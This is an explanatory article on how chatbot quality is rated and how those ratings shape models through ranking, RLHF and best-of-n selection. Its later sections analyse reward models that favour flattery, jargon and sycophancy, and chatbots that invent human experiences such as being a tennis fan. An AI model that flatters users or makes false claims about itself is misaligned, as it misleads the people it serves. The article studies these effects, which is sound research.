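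These findings are compatible. If 51% of Americans and 49% of Britons prefer one model to another, knowing someone's country hardly helps to predict their choice, but that model still wins in the US and loses in the UK. When models are this close, the make-up of the rater pool can determine which one a developer releases.

Differences in raters' experience may also matter. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, compared how four groups rated conversations from the same four chatbots: students who had chatted with the bots, students who only read the transcripts, crowdworkers, and chatbot developers. Agreement between groups was low, rarely above 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On a five-point scale for informativeness, which they defined much as Google defined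 specificity, agreement ranged from −0.30 to 0.16.

When Finch and colleagues averaged the ratings to compare chatbots, most groups gave similar results on five-point scales. Choices between pairs of conversations varied more from group to group. Developers differed most from the other groups and tended to find larger gaps between chatbots, but there were only three developers.

### Separating a strict rater from a poor reply

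Individual raters also differ in how they use the scale. A *severe* rater gives low scores whatever the quality of the reply, and a *lenient* rater gives high ones. A rater with a *central tendency* avoids the ends of the scale, which makes good and bad replies look more alike than they are.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) gives an example of two people who rated the trustworthiness of the same AI-written texts. The first rater's scores averaged 3.53 and the second's averaged 2.75. Adding the difference of 0.78 to each of the second rater's scores would not make the two sets match, because the raters disagreed mostly in the middle and upper part of the scale.

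Psychometricians often handle such differences with a *many-facet Rasch model*, which estimates the quality of each reply and the severity of each rater together. The version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) amounts to this formula:

log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − ρ − τ<sub>k</sub>

The left side of the equation is the log-odds that a reply gets score k rather than the score just below it. Here θ is the reply's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and the threshold τ<sub>k</sub> is how hard it is to move up to score k. The log-odds rise with the reply's quality and fall with the rater's severity.

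Suppose Ana and Ben label replies as interesting or not. For simplicity, assume that each chatbot's replies are all equally good and set δ and τ to zero, so the log-odds of "interesting" are θ − ρ. Ana and Ben first rate the same replies from one chatbot. Ana marks 73% as interesting and Ben marks 27%, which gives log-odds of about 1 and −1. Because they rated the same replies, the difference of 2 must come from the raters. If their severities average zero, Ana's is −1 and Ben's is 1.

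Ana then rates only chatbot X and marks 82% of its replies as interesting, while Ben rates only chatbot Y and marks 62%. Y is the better chatbot despite its lower percentage, because Ben is the more severe rater. The percentages correspond to log-odds of about 1.5 for X and 0.5 for Y, and adding each rater's severity gives a quality of 0.5 for X and 1.5 for Y. A rater of average severity would therefore mark 62% of X's replies as interesting and 82% of Y's.

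The correction works only because Ana and Ben rated some of the same replies. If they had no replies in common, and no other raters linked them, nobody could tell whether Ben was strict or had been given worse replies.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a more flexible version to news summaries that 15 trained raters had scored on seven-point scales. This version gives each rater a separate set of thresholds, so it can capture central tendency as well as severity. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale gives extreme scores only to exceptionally good or bad summaries, so that rater's thresholds are far apart.

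In the raw averages, a model called T5 scored higher than the models trained on human feedback. After the adjustment, two of the human-feedback models moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. An unusually severe rater who favoured the middle of the scale had scored one of those two. The paper presents the study as a proof of concept. The researchers fitted the statistical model separately for each summarising system because a combined version did not work, so the new ranking is less certain.

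Researchers can use the same method when AI models do the rating. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied it to nine language models that had labelled hate speech. The models differed systematically from human raters in severity, in how they used the scale and in how much the order of the questions affected them.

But a Rasch model of this kind can't correct a bias that all raters share. Suppose chatbot Z has a true quality of 0.5, the same as X, but sounds very confident, which adds 1 to the log-odds for every rater. The log-odds are then (0.5 + 1) − ρ. The model estimates severity from differences between raters, and this bias creates none. The model therefore counts the extra 1 as part of Z's quality and gives Z a score of 1.5, the same as Y. Recruiting more raters with the same bias would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

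Preference comparisons are also vulnerable to biases that raters share. When one person compares two replies, their harshness affects both equally, but a liking for confidence still favors the reply that sounds more confident. To detect a shared bias, researchers need evidence from outside the ratings, such as the error labels that Hosking and colleagues made themselves.

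## Whether the scores measure what they are named after

Psychologists checked scores against outside evidence long before chatbots existed. A questionnaire can give consistent scores for "anxiety" while measuring something else, such as how badly a student wants to do well. Psychologists' methods for checking such scores also work for a score named "interestingness".

### Treating a name as a hypothesis

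Some attributes have no fully trustworthy measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that anyone who claims to measure such an attribute should treat the claim as a hypothesis and test what it predicts.

Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students could also sweat at the news. Suppose X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety would explain this pattern much better than ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observations its *nomological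 network*.

A rubric usually gives a definition and an example or two, which are only the start of such a network. If an interestingness score measures how interesting a reply is, people who are free to stop reading should continue more often after a high-scoring reply and remember that reply better the next day. The score should also change little when someone rewrites a reply to sound more confident without changing its content.

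Cronbach and Meehl also repeat a point about coaching from an earlier Gulliksen paper. A test still looks sound if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but if only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure of how well pupils think. Training a chatbot on interestingness ratings is a kind of coaching, so a rise in the ratings means little unless some other measure shows that readers are more interested.

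In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) describes two ways a score can fail. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the score misses part of what it is meant to measure. SSA doesn't cover empathy, as its inventors acknowledge, so it has this problem as a measure of human likeness. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that the score also responds to something else. For example, a history exam with difficult wording partly measures reading ability. A quality score that rises because a reply sounds confident has the same fault.

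Messick applies validity to how a score is interpreted and used, and holds that judging it fully includes considering the consequences of using the score. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reply with a much simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score instead of how the score correlates with other attributes.

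Suppose raters enjoy flattery, and an enjoyment score rises when a chatbot flatters them. The score may be valid on the causal definition, since the enjoyment exists and caused the rise. That doesn't settle whether a developer should train a chatbot on it. Messick would make that question part of judging validity, but would still distinguish this case from one in which flattery raises a score for interestingness. The interestingness score is a faulty measurement and the developer needs a better one, whereas the enjoyment score is a sound measurement with a bad result, so the developer needs a different goal.

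The causal definition also raises the question of whether there is anything to measure. An explanation of a chess opening may fascinate one reader and bore another, so interestingness may not be a property of the reply. Each reader's reaction certainly exists, and an average over raters can measure how people in that pool tend to react, which is less than the score's name implies.

### How far raters agree

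In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and say that validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Two crowdworkers who answer the same question about the same reply use almost identical methods, so their agreement is evidence of reliability.

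In Meena's tests on fixed conversations, five crowdworkers labelled each of 1,477 replies. Adiwardana and colleagues report average agreement of 76% on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. These percentages include agreement by luck, which *Krippendorff's alpha* takes into account:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

Here D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if raters assigned the same mix of labels at random. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

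Suppose raters call 90% of replies sensible. Two raters who ignored the replies and said "yes" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²) and disagree on 18%. If real raters disagree on 9%, alpha is 1 − 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, even though they agree on 91% of the replies.

Alpha for Meena's raters was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity, which means they were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement on sensibleness and less than a third of the way on specificity. If the agreement percentages refer to pairs of raters, chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement on sensibleness and 51% on specificity.

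The ratings of XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that the team also tested, show why correcting for chance agreement matters. Crowdworkers agreed more often about its specificity (81%) than about its sensibleness (77%), yet alpha was lower for specificity (0.40 against 0.54). They rated only 17% of its replies as specific, so two raters would often have both said "no" by chance.

Adiwardana and colleagues consider the agreement on Meena reasonable for subjective questions, and note that they always report combined labels. Combining labels makes them more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), estimates the reliability of an average of k raters when one rater has reliability r. With alpha in place of r, it gives five raters together a reliability of about 0.78 for sensibleness and 0.68 for specificity. A chatbot's overall score is steadier because it averages over many replies.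 The team evaluated one version of Meena seven times on fixed conversations and seven times in free chat, with new replies each time. The standard deviation of SSA was 2 percentage points on the fixed conversations and 1 point in free chat.

SSA is therefore not very reliable for judging a single reply, but it is repeatable as a score for a whole chatbot. That repeatability doesn't show what the score measures. If all raters gave confident replies the benefit of the doubt, their agreement, as measured by alpha, could even rise.

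Choosing questions because raters agree on them can also narrow what a score measures. The Meena and ACUTE-Eval teams both chose their questions partly this way. But people differ in what they find funny, so a question about wit may get low agreement even when every rater understands it and answers honestly. Cronbach and Meehl give a related warning that making a test's items more consistent with one another may lower its validity, unless the items should go together under the theory of the trait.

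### Reading a multitrait-multimethod table

Campbell and Fiske's method is to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. For a chatbot, the traits could be specificity and interestingness, and one method could be the usual yes/no ratings.

The other method should avoid asking for an opinion. To test specificity, a researcher could show people only the reply and ask them to pick which of ten conversations it came from. To test interestingness, the researcher could record how often people read on when they are free to stop. The invented numbers below show how the four measures might correlate across a few hundred replies, with each measure's reliability in brackets.

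| | Specificity, rated | Interestingness, rated | Specificity, tested | Interestingness, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, rated | (0.80) | | | |
| Interestingness, rated | 0.65 | (0.75) | | |
| Specificity, tested | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Interestingness, tested | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.80) |

*Convergent validity* requires different measures of the same trait to agree. The ratings and the matching test correlate at 0.55 for specificity, which is encouraging. The correlation is only 0.20 for interestingness, although both measures are reliable.

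*Discriminant validity* requires a measure to correlate less with measures of other traits than with other measures of its own trait. For specificity, the correlation between the ratings and the test (0.55) is well above the two correlations between ratings of one trait and the test of the other (0.30 and 0.25). Interestingness fails because its ratings correlate more strongly with the specificity test (0.30) than with the interestingness test (0.20).

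*Shared method variance* is the part of a correlation that comes from measuring two things in the same way. The two ratings correlate at 0.65, but the two tests correlate at only 0.20. If the tests are sound, the traits are only weakly related, and they look similar in the ratings because both ratings reflect the rater's general impression. Even specificity fails Campbell and Fiske's stricter comparison, because its ratings correlate more with ratings of another trait (0.65) than with a different measure of specificity (0.55).

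Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, nearly as high as the ratings' own reliabilities. The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at 0.10 to 0.16. The association test's low reliability (0.28 to 0.42) would have weakened any correlation with it, but the peer ratings still barely distinguished courtesy from honesty.

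The single factor behind HUMAINE's five questions is hard to interpret because the same people answered all five about the same pair of models, so the study measured several traits with only one method. An experiment with mismatched replies, like the one by Hosking and colleagues, is another way to address this problem.

Later researchers replaced Campbell and Fiske's reading of the table with statistical models that estimate trait and method effects separately. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to converge on a solution and make trait and method harder to tell apart. The paper proposes an updated version of the original framework.

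### The same questions about AI benchmarks

AI researchers have applied these ideas to benchmarks, the sets of test questions they use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles from leading conferences, calls for better evidence of construct validity and offers a checklist for new benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that the concept will help only if researchers also apply the formal models of measurement theory to their results.

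Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) carried out a large test of this kind in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. The team includes Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who work on applying measurement theory from the social sciences to computing.

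Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked models quite differently. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with each other as closely as benchmarks of the same capability did. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept, which is another example of shared method variance. The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In recent commercial releases, developers often report this score as their only measure of bias.

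These results don't show which benchmarks are wrong. Two bias benchmarks may disagree because they define bias differently, and Desai and colleagues had no validated benchmark to compare them with. Chat ratings also lack a validated measure to compare against, so the one outside check on SSA had to use another rating.

### SSA and human likeness

Adiwardana and the rest of the Meena team asked crowdworkers whether each reply looked like one a human might give in that context. They then plotted the share of replies judged human-like against SSA, with one point for each chatbot and one for humans. A straight line accounted for 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96). They say this gives them confidence that SSA captures important aspects of human likeness.

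The result does show that SSA put this small group of systems in roughly the right order. But each point is an average over a whole system, which can hide disagreement between the two measures about individual replies. Suppose raters approve 60 of chatbot A's 100 replies on each measure, and 80 of chatbot B's. The averages match, yet as few as 20 of A's replies might be approved on both measures. A developer who used SSA to choose between A's replies could then be favoring the less humanlike ones.

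The systems also ranged from weak chatbots to people, and over a range that wide, almost any two good qualities will rise together. Across versions of Meena, SSA tracked perplexity almost as closely as it tracked human likeness, with an R² of 0.93, because better models did better on both. To show that SSA measures human likeness in particular, the team would have needed to compare it with a quality that should differ from human likeness, such as fluency, and to include systems that had one quality without the other.

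XiaoIce may be such a system. Volunteers said that it showed empathy and personality, as its makers intended, but its SSA was only 31%. The comparison is unfair because volunteers shared accounts, which the chatbot used to build a profile of its user, and because the public version was limited. Still, it illustrates how SSA could miss part of human likeness. Engagingness and humanness can also differ. Adiwardana and colleagues note that the chatbots built by See and colleagues came close to people in engagingness but not in humanness.

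The crowdworkers also judged the same replies in the same setting, with only the question changed. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two methods were nearly identical, so a general liking for lively replies could have raised both scores.

Even a valid measure of human likeness would be a doubtful target. People scored 86% on SSA in free conversation and the full version of Meena scored 79%, so a gain of more than seven points would put Meena above people, and further gains would make it less like a person.

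A chatbot can also seem more human by inventing experiences, such as Meena's trip to the mall. Such inventions may raise both SSA and human-likeness scores, so checking SSA against human-likeness labels can't show whether SSA rewards them.

### Counting behaviours with ABC-Eval

Raters can report what a chatbot did more easily than how good it was. Finch and colleagues designed ABC-Eval, a set of 16 yes/no labels, on this principle. In their 2022 paper, they tested it against three more familiar methods: rating each reply from 1 to 5, rating each conversation from 1 to 5, and choosing between two conversations. These three methods each used the same eight labels, including quality, engagingness, informativeness and consistency. Together, the four methods had 40 labels.

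Forty-six undergraduates held 400 conversations with four chatbots, 100 with each, and rated each conversation afterwards on the eight qualities. The conversations averaged about 30 turns. Outside raters then applied all 40 labels. The labelling company Surge had picked these raters for their past performance, and they had to train on practice conversations for each ABC-Eval task before they could begin.

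A second rater labelled 100 of the conversations to measure agreement. Most ABC-Eval labels had higher agreement, measured by alpha, than most of the ratings and comparisons. Training may account for some of the advantage, but whether the bot contradicts something it said earlier is also a more definite question than how consistent it was.

Finch and colleagues then tested how well each label predicted the quality ratings from the students who had held the conversations. Different people supplied the labels and the ratings, so one person's general impression could not have produced the match. Labels for emotional understanding, relevance and consistency predicted quality well, and ABC-Eval's labels generally did better than ratings of the same traits. Common-sense mistakes were among the strongest predictors.

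Labels concerning knowledge and self-disclosure, such as accurate facts, invented or inaccurate facts, and statements about the bot's life and preferences, predicted quality poorly. These students' ratings therefore show no strong overall reward or penalty for a chatbot that described a life it had never had. The students may still have cared about such claims, liking some and disliking others. Factual errors appeared in under 1% of replies from at least one of the chatbots, too rarely to explain much of the difference in ratings between conversations.

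The labels also differed in how well they distinguished the four chatbots. With 32 conversations per chatbot, differences in factual errors were statistically significant for all six pairs of chatbots, and differences in self-contradiction for five. In whole-conversation ratings, differences were significant for two pairs on engagingness and only one on quality. In side-by-side choices, no label showed significant differences for more than two pairs.

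To test whether the labels measured different things, Finch and colleagues used each method's labels together to predict conversation quality, then removed them one at a time to see how much each contributed. Most of the ABC-Eval labels that helped predict quality added information that the other labels didn't. Labels for whole conversations overlapped far more, possibly because raters were reusing one overall impression. Together, the ABC-Eval labels also explained more of the variation in quality than the labels from any other method tested.

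The study covered only four chatbots, chosen in 2021, and one group of outside raters. The researchers also used these results to choose ABC-Eval's final labels, so the final set needs a test on new conversations. Labelling a conversation took a median of about 15 minutes, compared with 3 for rating it as a whole. Finch and colleagues recommend whole-conversation ratings for measuring overall quality, with behaviour labels added to identify particular strengths and weaknesses.

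### What each score can support

*Sensibleness* is the best supported of Google's criteria. Raters agree on it more than on specificity, and in ABC-Eval several of its ingredients, such as relevance, common sense and consistency, predicted what other people thought of a conversation. But raters miss false claims, especially confident ones, and factual errors in ABC-Eval had little connection with quality. A high score is therefore evidence that a chatbot is coherent, but not that it is accurate. Adiwardana and colleagues themselves suggest splitting the criterion into parts, including factual correctness.

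*Specificity* passes an easy but useful test. Cronbach and Meehl suggest comparing groups that ought to differ, and the trivial "I don't know" program scored zero, so the label detects stock replies. It is less dependable for borderline cases because its alpha is low, and a reply can be linked to its context without being informative.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) suggests that specificity does not imply interest either. In the study, 189 crowdworkers chatted with one of four language models about everyday social situations, then marked individual replies using questions based on Google's. OpenAI's Davinci was rated the most specific of the four and the least interesting.

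| Model | Specific replies | Interesting replies | Replies that did not put users off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 92% | 27% | 91% |
| Jumbo | 84% | 32% | 87% |
| TextDavinci | 83% | 36% | 91% |
| TextBabbage | 81% | 30% | 88% |

This is weak evidence that people can tell the two qualities apart. It comes from only four models, and Lee and colleagues mark none of the differences in interestingness as statistically significant. The published wording of the question also had users mark replies that were "particularly interesting or boring", so a dull reply could have raised the score.

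*Interestingness* as Google measures it in SSI is harder still to validate, because a reply can be labeled interesting only if it has already been labeled specific. Suppose raters find half of all replies specific, and would find 40% of replies interesting whether or not they were specific. The rule removes the interesting label from replies that aren't specific, leaving it on 20% of all replies. The two labels then correlate at 0.5, even though the raters' opinions on the two qualities were unrelated. A correlation between the parts of SSI therefore can't show that they belong in one score. The interestingness score shows only that most of a reply's raters found it interesting after it passed the earlier questions. Any broader claim needs outside evidence, such as whether people read on.

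If *enjoyment* or *engagingness* simply means how much a rater enjoyed a conversation, asking that rater is about as direct a measure as anyone could want. The answer is harder to treat as a measure of the chatbot's quality, since the whole-conversation labels in ABC-Eval overlapped heavily and separated few of the chatbots. Small changes to the question also change what it measures. Lee and colleagues measured users' inclination to continue by asking which replies made them *not* want to talk to the chatbot again, then reversing the score. Davinci and TextDavinci tied at 91%, so both put users off about equally rarely. But when the same users rated from 1 to 5 whether they would want to talk to the chatbot again, TextDavinci averaged 4.09 and Davinci 3.80.

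## How scores are turned into model behaviour

A developer who selects replies by a score gets more of whatever that score measures. LaMDA is a useful historical case because Google published the steps from raters' labels to the chatbot's replies.

### From five raters to one reply

Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each 14 to 30 turns long, and other crowdworkers labelled the replies. Thoppilan and colleagues put the total at 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another, perhaps because the smaller figure counts only the chatbot's turns. A reply is labelled "sensible" if at least three of five raters say "yes", so a reply that two raters found odd gets the same label as one that all five accepted.

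The team then trained LaMDA to predict the ratings. Each training example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality and a rating of 1 or 0, and the training corrected only the model's prediction of the rating. The same model also writes the replies, so scoring a reply takes little extra computation. The later steps use these predictions instead of human ratings.

When a user writes something, LaMDA generates several candidate replies. The system discards any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold and ranks the others by this formula:

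3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The user sees the highest-scoring reply. Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness triple weight because this worked well for all their measures. Sensibleness matters even more than that weight implies, because a "no" on sensibleness also counts as a "no" on the other two criteria.

The table applies the formula to three replies to "I love tennis". The probabilities are invented.

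| Reply | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice." | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.92 |
| "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 3.94 |
| "I'm a program and have never seen a match, but why does the scoring go 15, 30, 40?" | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 3.15 |

The claim to be a fan wins easily. The candid reply loses only because of its low figure for sensibleness, which rests on a guess that raters would find such an admission odd. If they found the candid reply as sensible as the one about Federer, more of them could also call it specific. With probabilities of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.40, it would score 4.01 and win.

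The ranking also depends on which candidates the model produces. If every candidate reply sounds like it came from a tennis fan, the top-ranked one will too. Half of LaMDA's original training data was dialogue from public forums, where people talk about their own lives. When LaMDA slipped out of character while playing Mount Everest, Thoppilan and colleagues attributed this to training data that mostly shows "people acting as people".

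### From choosing replies to learning them

Ranking changes only what the user sees, but the team also used the predictors to change the model itself. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training data, kept the 800,000 that scored well on safety and quality, and trained LaMDA to write replies like those.

Suppose that 20% of the 2.5 million turns claimed personal experience, and that 40% of these passed the filter, compared with 30% of the rest. The filter would keep 32% of all turns, as it actually did, and 25% of those would claim personal experience. A model trained on them would make such claims more often, even before ranking. The ranking would then make a second selection, from candidates that already contained more of these claims.

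After this training, with filtering and ranking in place, the largest LaMDA model's quality scores rose from 80.2% to 92.8% for sensible replies, from 49.8% to 77.1% for specific ones and from 15.8% to 23.2% for interesting ones. After all its fine-tuning, the smallest model scored 74.8% for specificity, far above the untuned largest model, which was nearly 70 times its size. The human-labelled data behind these gains amounted to less than 0.001% of the original training data, so a small set of ratings can change a model a great deal. The six scores in the main results don't measure whether claims to human experience became more common.

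### From comparisons to rewards

To train a reward model on comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each reply a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked, and if one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. If raters pick a reply in which the chatbot claims to be a tennis fan over an otherwise equal reply 60% of the time, its score should end up higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

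The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't bring any gain, so r − β log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging this gives:

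new probability ∝ old probability × e<sup>r/β</sup>

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. A small β means a weak penalty, and so strong training.

This formula can turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. Suppose the original model claims to be a fan in half of its replies to the remark about tennis, and those replies have the advantage of 0.41. With β at 1, the odds of the claim rise by a factor of 1.5, so the trained model makes it 60% of the time, which is how often raters chose it. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, and the model makes the claim 98% of the time, even though raters chose the other reply 40% of the time.

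*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses a similar case with two possible replies. Even with β at 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if the original model was equally likely to give either reply. The paper calls the extreme form of this distortion "preference collapse".

The effect also depends on how common a trait was before training. If only 1% of the original replies claimed to be a fan, weak training (β at 1) would raise the share to just 1.5%, but strong training (β at 0.1) would raise it to 37%. A rare trait therefore tends to stay rare unless training is strong.

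The formula describes an ideal end point that training only approximates. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

### How far a weakly related trait moves

Many traits are a matter of degree, and a reward depends on many things at once. Let t be the strength of a trait, such as how strongly a reply claims human experience. Suppose that r and t are jointly normal across the original model's replies to a prompt, which means that each follows a bell curve and that they are related in a straight line. Training then changes the average of the trait by:

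shift in t = Cov(r, t) / β

The covariance, Cov(r, t), is the correlation between the reward and the trait multiplied by both standard deviations. The formula works because multiplying a bell curve by e<sup>r/β</sup> shifts it without changing its width. The average reward shifts by the reward's variance divided by β, and the average trait shifts in proportion to the covariance. Shapira and colleagues prove that roughly the same formula holds for other distributions when training changes the model only slightly.

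A developer can also leave the model alone, generate n candidates and keep the one with the highest reward, much as LaMDA's ranking does. The shift is then:

shift in t = ρ × m<sub>n</sub> × σ<sub>t</sub>

Here ρ is the correlation between reward and trait, σ<sub>t</sub> is the trait's standard deviation, and m<sub>n</sub> is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m<sub>n</sub> is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The winning reply's reward is on average m<sub>n</sub> standard deviations above the mean, and the trait rises on average by ρσ<sub>t</sub> for each of those standard deviations.

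If the trait's correlation with reward is 0.1, it accounts for only 1% of the variation in reward. Choosing the best of 16 replies then raises the trait by 0.1 × 1.77, or about 0.18 standard deviations. If 5% of the original replies claimed human experience strongly enough to bother a careful reader, about 7% of the chosen ones would, an increase few people would notice.

Suppose the developer trains a new model to imitate the chosen replies and repeats the process for five rounds in total. If the correlation and the spread stay the same, the trait rises by 0.88 standard deviations, and about 22% of replies cross the same line. Training directly on the reward has a similar effect. With β set to a fifth of the reward's standard deviation, the trait rises by half a standard deviation, and about 13% of replies cross the line. But the average reward also rises by five standard deviations, to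 a level the original model almost never reached, so raters have probably judged few replies like these.

Adding candidates has less effect than adding rounds. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that when rewards have normal tails, the top score grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the expected top score is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, less than twice the figure for 16.

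### Reward models that exaggerate a small bias

These calculations take the reward as given, but a reward model may already favour some features of an answer more strongly than the people whose choices trained it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate the feature, and three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs for each feature.

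On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's. People slightly disliked the exaggerated answers, while the reward model tended to score them higher. In 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. Jargon may often have come with real expertise in those answers, which would explain why people liked it less when the experiment tested it on its own.

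Part of the contrast may come from how Bharadwaj and colleagues counted. They recorded which answer the reward model scored higher, but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a score bonus of only 0.18, but that is enough to put the answer with jargon ahead every time if the two are otherwise equal. Keeping only the top-scoring reply has the same effect, so the counting method reflects a real danger.

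The training data seems to be at least partly responsible. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on examples in which the answer with an exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured such answers fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Not every bias had grown, since the models favoured lists and agreement about as often as people did even before this training. Newer reward models may also be less sycophantic. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found much less sycophancy in four recent models than in an older one, though none of the four was free of it.

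Collecting more comparisons won't remove a bias that most raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour text to which the original model already assigns high probability, even when two answers are equally correct. A reward model that captured people's preferences perfectly would therefore still score conventional text higher. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in the raters' state could similarly enter the reward and grow during training.

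Averaging several reward models has a similar limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that averaging reduced the exploitation of errors but did not fix some problems, because all the models made similar mistakes.

### Why a leaderboard can miss the drift

Many leaderboards rank chatbots by how often people prefer one to another. Suppose chatbot A has a Bradley–Terry score of 1 and chatbot B has 0.5, so people choose A over B 62% of the time. Both developers then train on similar ratings, and both chatbots start to flatter users, which adds 1 to each score. The gap is still 0.5, so people still choose A 62% of the time. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so they can't reveal a change that shifts every chatbot's score by the same amount.

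Keeping an old chatbot on the leaderboard would show that the newer ones had shifted, but the shift would look like progress. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) suggests a way to see why. Suppose one version of a model draws 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest reward score, while another version draws a single reply and uses it. Barring ties, the best-scoring of the 17 replies is among the 16 with probability 16/17, so the selecting version wins 94% of the time if the judges rank replies as the reward model does. That win rate would be the same whether the reward measured flattery or wit.

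In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies, including a win rate, can reliably distinguish a reward that has lost its bias from one whose bias has moved to another feature. They also produced such a shift by adding a length penalty while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. To detect this kind of shift, a developer has to measure the traits themselves in the trained model's own replies.

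### Where the normal approximation fails

Some traits are either present or absent, such as a reply's claim to be from a tennis fan, and some scores have a ceiling, such as LaMDA's ranking score, which can't exceed 5. A bell curve may describe the middle of such a distribution, but it doesn't fit near the limits.

Rare replies with very high rewards cause a different problem, as Shapira and colleagues show with a theoretical example. For example, suppose half of a model's replies claim to be a fan and score 1. The other replies score 0, except for one in 100 of them that makes a brilliant observation and scores 5. The claims have the higher average score, so gentle training favours them. With β at 2, their share rises from 50% to 60%. Their share is only 52% with β at 1 and falls to 3% with β at 0.5, because the rare brilliant replies then dominate. A normal approximation based on the average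 scores would predict a steady rise as β falls.

A few wildly overrated replies can dominate training. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse errors in reward scores that have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. With such errors, a model can earn an enormous average reward while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. If the errors have light tails and are unrelated to true quality, training can keep improving quality. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 pieces of text from a Llama chatbot, the scores looked roughly normal. This gives some support to the assumption of light tails, but they tested only one reward model, and they think that errors probably depend on quality in practice.

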